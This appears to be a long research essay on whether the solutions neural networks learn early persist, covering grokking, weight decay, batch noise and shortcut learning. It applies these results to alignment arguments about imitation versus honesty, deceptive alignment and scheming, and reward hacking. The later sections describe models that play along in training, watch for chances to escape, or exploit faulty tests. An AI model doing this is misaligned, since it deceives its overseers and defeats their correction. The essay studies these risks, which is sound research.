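With only one gap length, R = 1. If the gaps 10 to 19 are equally likely, the largest term is 0.1 × 1/10 and the sum is 0.1 × (1/10 + 1/11 + … + 1/19), so R is about 0.14. For equally likely gaps from 1 to 10, R is 0.34, because the shortest gap accounts for much of the sum. If the probability of each of these gaps is instead proportional to its length, R falls to 0.10.

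The theorem gives two thresholds for R, both of order 1/N, where N is the number of different trigger tokens. If R is below the lower threshold, the trained model copies correctly for every pair of gaps that fits in its context. If R is above the upper one, the model fails on some sequences. The theorem does not give the constants, so we cannot tell from R = 0.14 alone which mechanism the trained model will use.

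The thresholds come from comparing the signals for positional links and for the content rule. The model learns a different positional link from each gap length, such as "from position 9, look at position 5", with a strength roughly proportional to q(ℓ)/ℓ. The strength is divided by ℓ because attention starts out spread evenly over the whole sequence, so each token in a longer sequence gets less of it. The content rule is the same for every gap, so its signals add up, but they are divided among the N triggers. The strongest positional link therefore outweighs the content rule when R is larger than about 1/N.

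Here, early signal strength provably determines which mechanism is selected, but this follows from the training procedure. Training consists of only one large gradient step on the matrix that produces the outputs, then one on the matrix that controls attention. Both mechanisms appear in the same step, so neither is learned faster, and the stronger one has no later steps in which to lose its advantage. The weights also start at zero, so with unlimited data every run has the same result.

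Experiments with ordinary training add some support. Kawata and colleagues trained all the parameters of a three-layer transformer at the same time, with AdamW, a common optimiser that includes weight decay. A wider range of gaps again led to more correct copying on unequal gaps and fewer positional errors, though the change was less sharp than in the simplified model. They stopped each run once accuracy on sequences like the training data passed 90 per cent. The experiment shows that data diversity affects which mechanism leads at that point, but it doesn't test whether the lead would survive further training.

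### Training speed and marginal likelihood

A result from Bayesian statistics appears to connect speed with selection more directly. A model's marginal likelihood is the probability that parameters drawn at random from its starting distribution would produce the training labels. For labels without noise, this is the probability P(S) from the comparison between SGD and random sampling. Probability theory allows us to split it up one example at a time:

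log P(D) = log P(D₁) + log P(D₂ | D₁) + … + log P(Dₙ | D₁, …, Dₙ₋₁).

Each term in the log marginal likelihood is minus the loss on the next example for a learner that has already updated on all the earlier ones. The marginal likelihood is therefore high when the total loss along the learning curve is low. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (Lyle, Schut and colleagues, 2020) concluded that models which train faster have a higher marginal likelihood. If we treat imitators and honest answerers as two models with equal prior probability, a Bayesian learner will favour the one with the higher marginal likelihood.

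Speed here means the number of examples a learner needs, not the number of gradient steps. Lyle and colleagues proved that, for linear models and infinitely wide networks, the losses from a suitable series of gradient-descent runs give a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. They conjectured a similar link for ordinary networks. In tests on images of clothing, networks with a smaller sum of training losses had lower loss on new images. When SGD trained several networks as a combination, it also gave more weight to those that did better on new images.

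A related theorem about weights for combinations of linear models assumes that the models' errors are independent. Independence is doubtful for two policies that end up giving the same answer to every training question.

The conclusion about speed also doesn't always hold. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, point out that it assumes the models start with equal losses. Suppose model A gives the correct label a probability of 0.01 on each of the first two examples and 0.99 from then on. Model B gives it 0.5 on each of the first ten and 0.99 from then on. A becomes accurate after two examples and B after ten, but over those ten examples A's total loss is 9.3 and B's is 6.9. B's marginal likelihood is therefore more than ten times higher.

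Lotfi and colleagues compared two models of a curve made by adding up waves of nine frequencies. One model included all nine frequencies and the other only three. After about 50 data points, the nine-frequency model predicted new points better, but its poor early predictions kept its marginal likelihood lower until there were 297 points. They suggest leaving out the first part of the learning curve when calculating marginal likelihood, which reversed the ranking in a test with 100 points.

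Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, accept the objection about speed but describe the wider debate over using marginal likelihood to choose models as "far from concluded". The identity helps with the disputed step in alignment arguments only if speed means total loss per example and SGD finds each solution about as often as Bayesian sampling would. Mingard and colleagues' measurements support the second condition only approximately. Neither condition is about which policy a network reaches in fewer gradient steps.

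### Conditions for an early lead to persist

If a run ends while the rival is still undeveloped, the early solution wins. If the run continues, the inference from learning order to outcome is sound when all of the following hold:

1. The early solution leaves almost no error that the rival could reduce. This requires a tie in training loss, or exceptions that the network can memorise.
2. The rival is still very small at that point. Qiu and colleagues found that some pairs of rules develop at the same time, so that there is no clear moment when one has finished and the other has not begun.
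3. Nothing else moves the network to the rival in the time that remains. Weight decay, large steps or a change in the data could all do so.
4. The same solution comes first in nearly every run. If imitation comes first in 70 per cent of runs and the leader always wins, its selection probability is 70 per cent.

The second condition is hard to check for honest question answering, because earlier training may already have built much of the machinery that the intended policy needs.

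Even when these conditions fail, the faster solution may still win more often, because whatever makes it fast can also give it an advantage at the end, as in the theorem by Pezeshki and colleagues. If imitation wins because it is learned first, training the model to answer honestly before it learns to imitate could change the outcome. Changing the order would not help if the final loss and penalties favour imitation, and developers would then have to change the data, the penalty or the network.

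## When an early lead does not last

A network can lose the solution it learned first for three reasons. Weight decay and other regularisation keep acting after the network fits the data, the randomness of small batches keeps moving the parameters, and developers may change the training data. These causes work at very different speeds, and any of them can push the network towards the wrong solution.

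### Memorising first, generalising later

The best-studied reversal is grokking. In the usual task, a network is given two numbers, a and b, and has to output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, trained a small network on 40 per cent of the 9,409 possible pairs for p = 97. Within a million steps it got every training pair right but did little better than guessing on the others. After roughly ten times as many steps, its accuracy on the other pairs jumped to 100 per cent.

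At first the network has in effect stored a table of answers, but later it uses a rule that works for every pair of numbers. According to *The Geometry of Grokking*, such networks end up arranging their internal representations of the numbers in a circle, like the hours on a clock. The table and the rule both fit the training data, and the network learns the table first, so anyone who predicted the result of a long run from learning order alone would wrongly choose the table.

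### Two biases in one training run

Lyu and colleagues proved that early and late training can favour different solutions. Their theorem makes the same assumption about scaling the parameters as the earlier maximum-margin results for nonlinear networks. The starting weights are a large factor α times a fixed list of numbers, which is chosen so that the network's initial output is zero. The weight decay strength λ is small.

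1. Decay shrinks the weights in proportion to α·exp(−λt), while their direction hardly changes.
2. As long as the weights are large, a tiny change in direction has a large effect on the output, so the network can fit the data by turning very slightly.
3. Because it turns so little, the network behaves like a linear model whose features never change. Training finds the maximum-margin solution for that linear model.
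4. At about t = (1/λ)·log α, the factor α·exp(−λt) has fallen to 1. Fitting the data now takes a larger change in direction, so the features change too, and the network moves towards a wide margin for its own parameter norm.

With λ = 0.001 and α = 100, the switch comes near t = 4,600. Raising α to 10,000 only doubles the wait. Halving λ also doubles it. When α is very large, the switch is short compared with the wait.

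The large starting weights create the early bias, and the small decay eventually ends it. In the clock experiment, larger starting weights or weaker decay delayed the jump. Without decay, the network still generalised in the end, but gradually, and with too much decay it could not fit the training data.

In one case, the labels depended on only 3 of 100,000 inputs, and there were 256 training examples. Ignoring constants, generalising takes about 300,000 examples with the early bias, which spreads weight over all the inputs, and about 100 with the late bias, which concentrates weight on a few. As expected, accuracy on new data rose to 100 per cent after the switch to the late bias.

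The switch can also make a network worse on new data. When Lyu and colleagues generated the labels from a rule that suited the early bias, the network reached 100 per cent accuracy on new data and later fell to nearly 50 per cent, no better than chance. They call this "misgrokking". Boursier and colleagues note that their theorem about slow drift does not by itself imply better performance on new data.

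### Which solution needs smaller parameters

To predict which way a reversal will go, we need to know which solution the late bias favours. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) suggests comparing the efficiency of circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular computations. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces equally large outputs with a smaller parameter norm. Under weight decay, a network that already classifies everything correctly can still lower its total penalty by strengthening an efficient circuit and weakening an inefficient one.

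They illustrated this with a simulation of two ready-made circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises, in which training adjusts only the strength of each. When the generalising circuit was slower but more efficient, it began to grow noticeably at around step 2,500 and then replaced the memorising one. When it was slower and less efficient, it never grew. When both learned at the same speed and the generalising circuit was more efficient, there was no delay. In these runs, the outcome depended on efficiency and the time it took depended on speed, much as in the three-parameter model with decay.

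The general circuit should become more efficient relative to the memorising circuit as the dataset grows, because only the memorising circuit has to store each new example. Varma and colleagues checked this with networks that could only memorise because their training labels were random. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger parameters to produce the same outputs, while networks that used the general rule did not.

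This implies a critical dataset size, below which memorising is more efficient than learning the general rule. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network would lose the general rule if training continued on too few examples. They tested this on networks that had learned clock addition from every possible pair. When training continued on a small enough subset, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to near zero. The size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of weight decay. Near the critical size, at least 6 of 200 runs ended with middling accuracy, apparently using both the memorising circuit and the general one.

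The argument from dataset size does not apply to Christiano's problem, because the imitation policy is also a general rule. Once a model can predict what people would say, fitting another question that people answer correctly does not increase the size of its parameters any more than it would for an honest model. Weight decay would favour whichever policy needs smaller parameters, and more data of the same kind would not obviously change which one that is.

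### Whether the norm has to fall

Networks sometimes grok without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues call the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suspect that gradient descent's implicit bias has an effect similar to that of weight decay. Boursier and colleagues say grokking without weight decay can happen in classification, but they know of no case in regression, where the loss can reach zero, after which nothing moves the parameters.

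Newer experiments show that grokking does not require a falling weight norm. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) attributes many failures to grok without regularisation to rounding errors in softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. Networks with a more stable replacement for softmax grokked on several standard tasks without regularisation.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, also saw networks grok without weight decay while their norms rose. A student network learned addition modulo 107 partly by matching the output probabilities of a teacher network that had already grokked addition modulo 113. The student generalised from 20 per cent of the pairs, whereas networks without a teacher failed to do so even after 30,000 iterations. This is weaker evidence against the efficiency account, because the teacher's probabilities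 may have steered the student towards the general rule.

The norm still affects how long grokking takes. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), five networks of the same width grokked at similar norms, which suggested that a network must first shrink to some threshold. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this by holding the norm fixed throughout training. Their networks grokked at whatever norm they were held at, but took longer at higher norms. The time was proportional to

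exp(7.5·ρ),

where ρ is the fixed norm divided by the norm at which the same network groks when left alone. Holding the norm 10 per cent higher therefore roughly doubles the wait. Rescaling the weights only once changed it by no more than about 15 per cent.

These results are compatible with the efficiency account, because a network with a fixed total norm can still lower its loss by shifting some of that norm to the more efficient circuit. But they may not carry over to language models, most of which use LayerNorm or something similar. The effect changed when Truong and colleagues added LayerNorm, which rescales a network's internal activations and so loosens the link between the size of the weights and the function they compute.

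### Noise from small batches

Random batches can also move a network between solutions. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, studied this with Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits printed in red or green. The network had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. In training, 90 per cent of the low digits were red and 90 per cent of the high ones were green. The network learned colour first, but digit shape later became dominant. Colour accounts for about 25 per cent of the variation between images and digit group for about 17 per cent, which may be why the network learned colour first.

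Colour gives the wrong answer for a tenth of the images, so relying on colour alone gives a higher loss than classifying every image correctly. But both full-batch gradient descent and SGD with batches of 128 closed this gap and reached perfect training accuracy.

Li and colleagues examined how the networks' outputs for each image would respond to small changes in the parameters. Images of the same colour had similar responses after full-batch training, while small-batch training produced similar responses for images in the same digit group. But accuracy on new images with the same colour pattern was 97.1 per cent for full batches and 98.1 per cent for small ones. Colour alone would give 90 per cent, so both networks had learned a good deal about shape.

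Their theoretical explanation treats each training image as a player in a game. An image can push the network towards reading either the colour or the digit, and its payoff is the fall in its own loss. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and images occasionally switch at random. With full batches, each image's payoff depends on what all the others do. Pushing towards the digit has the higher payoff only if more than half of the images already do so, and in the long run every image pushes towards colour.

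With small batches, images that push towards the digit sometimes land in the same batch by chance. If the colour-reading part of the network has already had enough training, such a batch strengthens the digit strategy more than a batch of images that all push towards colour strengthens the colour strategy. In the long run, the digit strategy takes over.

Both theorems assume that the network has separate groups of neurons for colour and for digits, and that the connections between the groups have a negligible effect over time. In one trained network, Li and colleagues retrained the final layer on each feature and found that only four of its 32 inputs mattered, three for digits and one for colour. The retraining used a penalty that favours using few inputs, so the result is only modest support for the assumption, and it doesn't show that earlier layers were separate. The assumption would be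 doubtful for an honest policy and an imitation policy that both draw on the same knowledge of the world.

The theorems also apply to training that continues forever, and they give no estimate of how long the change takes. Li and colleagues warn that a shortcut with a large enough early lead may be very hard to remove.

### Changing the training data

A change in the data can reverse a preference much faster. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, added artificial textures to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each texture stood for one class, and the researchers varied how often it matched the object in the photograph. They then tested the networks on images whose texture and object belonged to different classes. "Conflict accuracy" is the share of these images that a network classified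 by object.

They trained two kinds of image network with three random seeds each, then continued training them on data in which texture was a highly reliable predictor of the class.

| Texture matched object in early training | Conflict accuracy before the change | After one epoch of new data | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of images (chance) | 0.305 | 0.047 | 0.000 |
| 75% of images | 0.088 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

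Making the texture uninformative early in training greatly reduced the networks' reliance on it, but one epoch of the new data erased most of the benefit. After that epoch, the networks that had started with uninformative textures chose the class the texture indicated in 83 per cent of conflicts, up from 7 per cent.

One reason may be that these networks were still poor at recognising objects. Using texture could greatly reduce their loss, so the gradient towards it was strong. Gradient starvation might have protected a network that already classified the new images confidently by object. More of the benefit survived in a similar experiment with handwritten digits. After one epoch of texture-rich data, a small network whose early textures had matched 25 per cent of the time still had a conflict accuracy of 0.633, compared with 0.125 for one whose textures had matched 75 per cent.

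Blurring or otherwise degrading the images early in training did not help if the texture still predicted the class. The outcome depended on how reliably the texture did so.

Changing the training data can also erase a general rule. When Singh and colleagues retrained a network that had grokked addition for p = 113 on p = 107, it quickly learned the new task and forgot the old one. Adding a teacher's outputs to the training signal largely prevented the forgetting.

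### What can act during a short fine-tuning run

Fine-tuning trains a language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually for far fewer steps than its first round of training. Suppose it lasts 1,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1. Weight decay alone would then shrink the weights by one part in a million at each step, or about 0.1 per cent over the whole run.

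Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, give a way to estimate how long decay would need. They found that the delay between memorising and generalising is roughly proportional to

log(squared norm before ÷ squared norm after) ÷ (learning rate × weight decay).

In experiments on clock arithmetic, the ratio of squared norms was between 7.5 and 28.5. If these ratios held in the illustrative run and the constant of proportionality were 1, a reversal would take about two to three million steps. The law comes from small networks, but its estimate would have to be too high by a factor of more than a thousand for decay to matter in 1,000 steps.

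Decay has much more time to act in the first round of training. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.0003, the same weight decay and 100,000 steps, it would shrink the weights by 95 per cent if nothing opposed it.

Batch noise is present from the first step of fine-tuning, but it is unclear whether it can reverse a preference before fine-tuning ends. The theorems of Li and colleagues give no timescale, and in their experiment they trained image networks from scratch until the loss was zero.

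Changed data can reverse an early lead even in a short fine-tuning run, since fine-tuning is itself a change of data and a single epoch was enough in the CIFAR-10 experiment. But the new data favour honesty only if the honest policy has lower loss on them, and labels that contain the overseers' mistakes favour the other policy. If the two policies tie on every fine-tuning example, the data favour neither, and decay has too little time to change the outcome. An early lead is therefore more likely to survive a short fine-tuning run than a long run from scratch, though which policy starts ahead may depend on the model's earlier training.

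## Which claim each alignment argument needs

The best-known arguments about what training will produce mostly compare the losses or the complexity of two finished models, or depend on which part of a model forms first. They do not rely on lower bounds. These arguments need different premises, so evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

### Two reasons to expect imitation

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano gives two reasons why training might lead to imitation. First, when people make predictable mistakes in labelling the data, a model that imitates them gets a lower loss than one that answers honestly. This argument needs no premise about implicit bias or learning time, provided that training can find the imitation policy. Second, the model may have to predict people as part of its main task. It can then reuse that machinery to answer questions,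 whereas honest answering may need new machinery to translate what the model has learned into language.

The second reason is that imitation may be simpler to describe than honesty, which can hold even when every label is right. Christiano illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose the model's picture of the world takes a trillion bits to describe. Reading honest answers from it takes another 10,000 bits, but predicting what people would say takes only another 1,000, because the picture already includes people who use language. If each extra bit halved a policy's chance of selection, imitation would be 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as honesty.

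For a learner that follows Bayes' rule, complexity and loss are both measured in bits, so lower loss can make up for greater complexity. Suppose the example is reversed, so that honesty is simpler by 9,000 bits but the labellers sometimes make mistakes. If each mistaken label adds five bits more to the honest policy's loss than to the imitator's, 1,800 mistakes cancel honesty's advantage, and further mistakes put the imitator ahead.

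Gradient descent may not trade bits in this way, and a longer description does not always make a solution harder to find. The parity of a secret subset of 100 input bits takes only 100 bits to describe, but gradient descent practically never finds it when the subset is large. A linear model with a million weights takes far more bits to describe but is easy to train.

Christiano's second reason supports a preference among tied solutions if gradient descent favours policies that need less new machinery. It could also support a claim about learning time, since new machinery may take longer to build, but imitation would then have to keep its lead. Both arguments assume that earlier training has not already built the machinery for honest answers, and neither gives a lower bound.

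According to Christiano, many machine-learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect capable enough models to report their beliefs honestly. They hope that a simple translation from the model's knowledge into language exists and that training will find it. This argument also requires training to favour one of two policies that fit the labels equally well, but here it must favour honest reporting over imitation. The labels must also be accurate enough for both policies to fit them equally well.

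### Arguments about what comes first

Hubinger's argument for expecting deceptive alignment concerns a different bad policy, in which a model behaves well to survive training and pursue its own goal later. Hubinger makes the argument once assuming high path dependence and once assuming low, and only the first version needs a claim about the order in which the model learns things.

Both versions assume training so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what the developers want. Three kinds of model would then score perfectly. An internally aligned model has the developers' goal built in, while a corrigibly aligned model aims at whatever the developers want and has to work out what that is. A deceptively aligned model wants something else. (Hubinger borrows an analogy from Buck Shlegeris about people who follow the Bible perfectly. Jesus shares God's values, Martin Luther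 cares about doing what the Bible tells him, and Blaise Pascal wants to stay out of hell.)

With high path dependence, the argument runs as follows:

1. Early in training, the model picks up proxies, which are rough goals that usually lead to good results. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and a model learned to go right instead of seeking the coin.
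2. Improving the proxies brings diminishing returns, and so does learning about the world. Gradient descent therefore improves both together, and the model comes to understand its own training before its proxies are perfect.
3. The model now knows more about what the developers want than its goals reflect. Turning a proxy into a long-term goal fixes this in one simple change. A model that wants coins for ever has a reason to do exactly what training rewards until it is free to collect them.
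4. From then on, the model scores as well as its understanding allows, whatever its long-term goal is. Training therefore has no reason to change the goal.

This argument depends on whether a model perfects its proxies before or after it understands the training process, within the same run. We could not find that order by training an honest model and a deceptive model separately and timing them. Step 3 also relies on a loss gap, because the deceptive model outperforms the imperfect model it replaces. A fully honest model would remove that gap just as well, so the argument needs the model to become deceptive before it becomes fully honest, and then to stay deceptive.

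Hubinger makes an exception to step 4 because regularisation could still change the goal. This may matter in a long training run, since weight decay can replace one solution that fits the data with another long after the loss has stopped falling. *Scheming AIs* reports a related objection from Katja Grace that if many long-term goals produce the same behaviour in training, the model's goal may drift from one to another. The model could remain deceptive throughout, but if it foresaw the drift, it would have less reason to behave well to protect its present goal.

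Carlsmith calls the worrying case scheming, which means performing well in training to gain power later. A model can scheme only if it has situational awareness, meaning it understands the process training it. Carlsmith describes two ways training could produce a scheming model.

In one account of how scheming could arise, the model acquires an ambitious long-term goal for reasons unrelated to scheming. Once it becomes situationally aware, the goal gives it a reason to scheme. Carlsmith takes this account seriously but considers the appearance of such a goal one of its weaker parts. Developers could penalise a model for seeking power or satisfying its curiosity at the expense of the task. A model that did not yet understand its training would pursue the goal openly, and training would then change the goal. This correction might fail if the training situations were not varied enough, or if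 the model became situationally aware before the developers expected it to. A model trained on a large part of the internet may already be close to situational awareness.

The other path resembles Hubinger's step 3. When the model becomes aware of its training, its goals do not yet earn the maximum reward, and gradient descent moves it to the nearest goal that does. Carlsmith asks why that should be a schemer's goal. A model with the developers' goal, or with reward itself as its goal, would score equally well. Earlier training had to produce high reward without scheming, so it may have left the model closer to one of those goals.

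Gradient descent also has to reach the new goal through small changes that each improve performance. Evolution works under a similar constraint, which may be one reason animals have no wheels, though wheels may also have little use in nature. If no such series of changes led to scheming, training would not produce a schemer by this path. But that would only show a barrier from one starting point, which is weaker than a proof about every algorithm in some class.

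The evidence Hubinger cites on path dependence does not settle whether the order of learning matters. In one set of experiments, researchers fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT on the same data and found that some generalised very differently from others. Carlsmith points out that this shows sensitivity to random choices such as the starting parameters, but does not show that the order of learning affects the result. Parameters drawn at random until they fit the data would also differ from one draw to the next, even though nothing is learned in any order. Hubinger also cites grokking as evidence for low path dependence, but a network could reliably reach the same final rule partly because training always has to build things in the same order. A direct test would change the order while holding the final data and the training settings fixed.

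David Wheaton's optimistic argument also depends on order. He argues that a model will form good goals before it understands its training, so by the time it could deceive anyone, it will have no reason to. Hubinger describes the same path for an internally aligned model. He agrees that a model with perfect proxies would be stable, because deception could not improve its score, but considers this order very unlikely when the intended goal is complex.

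Wheaton's argument, like the pessimistic ones, depends on an early lead persisting. Even if the model learned honesty first, predictable label errors could give a rival a lower loss. Harder tasks could expose small faults in the good goal, and by then the model would understand its training. Regularisation could favour a different goal. Carlsmith also considers the possibility that training gradually turns one kind of model into another, which could happen to an honest model or a schemer.

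Anyone who rejects Hubinger's first argument because they think early leads do not last cannot then rely on Wheaton's. Pre-training, a language model's first round of training, makes the order of learning harder to predict because it can teach a model both what people mean by honesty and how machine learning works. However, a model can know how training works in general without realising that it is in training.

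### Comparing the finished models

For the case of low path dependence, Hubinger compares the three kinds of model by how simple they are to specify and how much computation they need. All three need the same understanding of the world and ability to plan, but their goals differ. An internally aligned model has to contain the developers' whole goal, and a corrigibly aligned one needs a reliable way of identifying it. A deceptively aligned model can have the simplest long-term goal available, so its advantage grows with the complexity of the developers' goal.

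Selecting for running speed favours honest models, because a deceptive model has to reason its way from its own goal to good behaviour. Hubinger doubts that developers could make much use of this. In one set of translation experiments, models only just large enough to fit their training data did worst on new data. Hubinger takes this as a sign that a strong preference for less computation would make models generalise badly.

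Hubinger measures the handicap of honest models in bits, and calls ten bits manageable and 10,000 much worse. If each bit halves the probability of selection, a ten-bit handicap means about one training run in a thousand produces an honest model. Hubinger does not know how large the handicap is.

Carlsmith suspects that schemers gain only a small advantage from having simpler goals. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1 per cent of its capacity to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up a millionth of the model. Schemers save even less than this, because they also need to understand honesty and reward to play along. They save only the parameters that would connect these concepts to their motives.

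A small difference in length between two solutions, measured in bits, could decide which one training selects, even if it is tiny compared with the model's capacity. Picking out one concept from 2⁵⁰ takes 50 bits, which is negligible next to a trillion parameters. But a learner that halved a solution's chances for every extra bit would favour a solution that was 50 bits shorter by a factor of about 10¹⁵. We would need to know how strongly gradient descent favours shorter solutions, and neither Hubinger nor Carlsmith has a measurement of this.

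Carlsmith's preferred explanation of why simplicity matters avoids this difficulty. A simpler goal uses fewer parameters, which leaves more that can help the model earn reward. The simplicity argument then becomes a claim about a loss gap, and a saving of less than a millionth of the model's capacity should make little difference. A schemer also has to do extra reasoning, which creates a gap in the other direction. It must decide to play along and keep checking for a real opportunity to escape, which may lower its score on the task.

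Carlsmith's best guess is that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, so a direct comparison favours models that do not scheme. Training is then most likely to produce a schemer by reaching such a goal early and getting stuck there. Persistence is therefore important to Carlsmith's case, though he also gives considerable weight to the number of goals that could lead to scheming.

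### Counting goals, functions and parameters

Carlsmith sets out a "strict" counting argument. Many long-term goals would lead a model to scheme and so to score well, but a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well. There are therefore more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith does not rely on this version, because training might favour one kind of model regardless of how many there are of each kind. Similarly, a person who prefers Mexican food may still eat at a Mexican restaurant in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, which is about how confident we should be rather than the probability that training selects a schemer. It holds only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility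 deserves substantial weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, show that the same reasoning leads to a false prediction about ordinary learning. They consider a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so nearly every function that fits the 992 examples is wrong almost everywhere else. A function drawn at random from those that fit would get about one new sum in 20,000 right.

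The function-counting argument therefore implies that networks will fit their training examples but fail on new ones. In practice, trained networks do generalise, and wider ones usually generalise better, even though they can represent more functions. Some "poisoned" networks fit their training data but do no better than chance on new data, so networks generalise despite being able to represent bad solutions.

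Hubinger replied in the comments that a sound argument has to count algorithms or parameter settings, and that many more of these implement a simple function than a complex one. Suppose every program is 100 bits long and can contain bits that it never uses. If a general rule takes 20 bits, the other 80 can be anything, so 2⁸⁰ programs follow the rule. If storing the training answers one by one takes 60 bits, only 2⁴⁰ programs do so, including all the different ways they behave on new inputs. About a trillion times as many programs follow the rule as memorise the answers.

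This way of counting makes generalisation the likely result. But it is now a simplicity argument, because the number of free bits depends only on the length of the description each solution needs. Schemers might still be more likely, since almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, while an honest model has to use some of its bits to specify the right goal.

Gradient descent, however, adjusts the parameters of a network with a fixed structure and size, so a result about programs may not apply to it. Hubinger would accept a count over a network's actual parameters but doubts that anyone understands them well enough to make one. Even a correct count would give selection probabilities only to the extent that gradient descent finds each solution about as often as random sampling does.

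*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to show how much depends on the method of sampling. Suppose someone draws a random chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle. We want the probability that it is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer depends on how the person draws the chord:

- Choosing the two end points at random gives 1/3.
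- Choosing a random point along a radius, then drawing the chord through it at right angles, gives 1/2.
- Choosing the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4.

Selection probability does not have this problem, because the network, data, optimiser and starting distribution together specify how training draws a solution. Counting goals amounts to drawing them by another method, and we have no reason to expect the two methods to give the same answer. In the comments, the essay's author points out that perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has readily produced intelligent animals with legs.

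Belrose and Pope also question whether a model has a separate goal to count or measure. In their view, an AI learns many habits that apply in different situations, and a goal is a human summary of the resulting behaviour. Hubinger's comparison requires swapping one goal for another while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, which is impossible if Belrose and Pope are right. Hubinger treats this division as a simplification and does not expect real models to divide so neatly.

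Belrose and Pope conclude that scheming is very unlikely to emerge spontaneously (perhaps 0.1 per cent or less). To establish this, they need not only to refute the counting argument but also to show that training favours other models over schemers, and they briefly offer reasons to think it does. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could escape.

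In reply, Carlsmith asked whether the bias that prevents overfitting also works against scheming. A schemer pursues the same goal during training and afterwards, so scheming is not obviously overfitting. The same doubt applies to imitation, which also generalises well to new questions of the kind used in training.

One reader of their essay returns to CoinRun, where the model learned to seek the coin after researchers moved it in just a couple of per cent of the training levels. Countless stranger goals would also have fitted those levels, so this is good evidence against treating all fitting goals as equally likely. It also shows that a loss gap can affect which goal a model learns, since going right no longer worked in every level. Developers lack the true answers they would need to use this remedy against imitation.

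### Rewards for behaviour the model never tries

In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions, and training makes the ones that earned more reward more likely. The reward for a behaviour therefore has no effect if the model never tries it. The arguments so far mostly leave this out and treat training as if it compared all the candidate policies.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen, 2025) separates two influences on which motivations training produces. Behavioural fitness is the degree to which a motivation causes behaviour that leads training to keep it. Implicit priors are everything else that makes some motivations more likely than others, including simplicity, running speed and what the model learned in pre-training. In imitation terms, a difference in fitness corresponds to a loss gap, and implicit priors help determine which of several equally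 fit motivations training produces.

Mallen's example is a coding model whose reward depends on passing tests and on a score from another model. Several motivations could lead the coding model to earn the maximum reward. It might want reward itself, or want long-term power and see reward as a way to get it. It might also have narrower aims, such as passing the tests and getting a high score from the other model, that together produce the same behaviour. These motivations earn the same reward if only one way of behaving earns the maximum, but they could lead to very different behaviour after training.

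If some of the tests are wrong, a model that does what the developers intended scores lower than one that passes the faulty tests too. Mallen does not conclude that the intended motivation will lose, because training rarely optimises behaviour fully, so a motivation with lower fitness can keep a large influence if the priors favour it. Mallen thinks many language models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning certain reward hacks, which are ways to score well without doing the intended task. These hacks would have raised their scores, but the models never tried them.

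A model with one parameter shows how large this effect can be. Let q be the probability that a model shows some rare behaviour, with q = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), and suppose that the behaviour earns one more unit of reward than the alternative. Gradient ascent on the average reward changes θ at the rate

q(1 − q).

When q is small, this rate is small too. If developers instead supply labelled examples of the behaviour and training lowers the loss −log q, θ rises at the rate

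1 − q,

which is close to 1 however rare the behaviour is. Solving the two equations gives the time that q needs to reach one half:

| Starting probability | Time with labelled examples | Time with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5.6 | 108 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.9 | 1,013 |
| 1 in a million | 14.8 | about 1,000,000 |

The time with labels grows with the logarithm of 1/q, and the time with rewards grows roughly in proportion to 1/q. The figures for rewards also assume that training can average over unlimited attempts. A real run gets no signal until the behaviour occurs. If its probability stays at one in a million, there is a 99 per cent chance that it will not occur once in 10,000 attempts. (In a large network, training on other behaviours could make it more or less likely in the meantime.)

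In reinforcement learning, a behaviour that is slow to be discovered may never be selected, even if it would score better. Mallen gives the example of an AI that tries a reward hack early in training, gets caught a few times and stops. A subtler version of the hack would have earned more than honest work, but the AI never tries it, so training has no higher reward to reinforce. The early policy therefore persists even though it leaves error that a rival policy could reduce.

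Training cannot reward a behaviour the model never tries, which helps developers when that behaviour is a reward hack. But if the model has learned to answer every question confidently and almost never admits it does not know, developers may never get the chance to reward the admission. They can add demonstrations or change how the model explores, so this barrier is not a lower bound, though if the behaviour is rare enough, the result of a single run looks the same as if it were.

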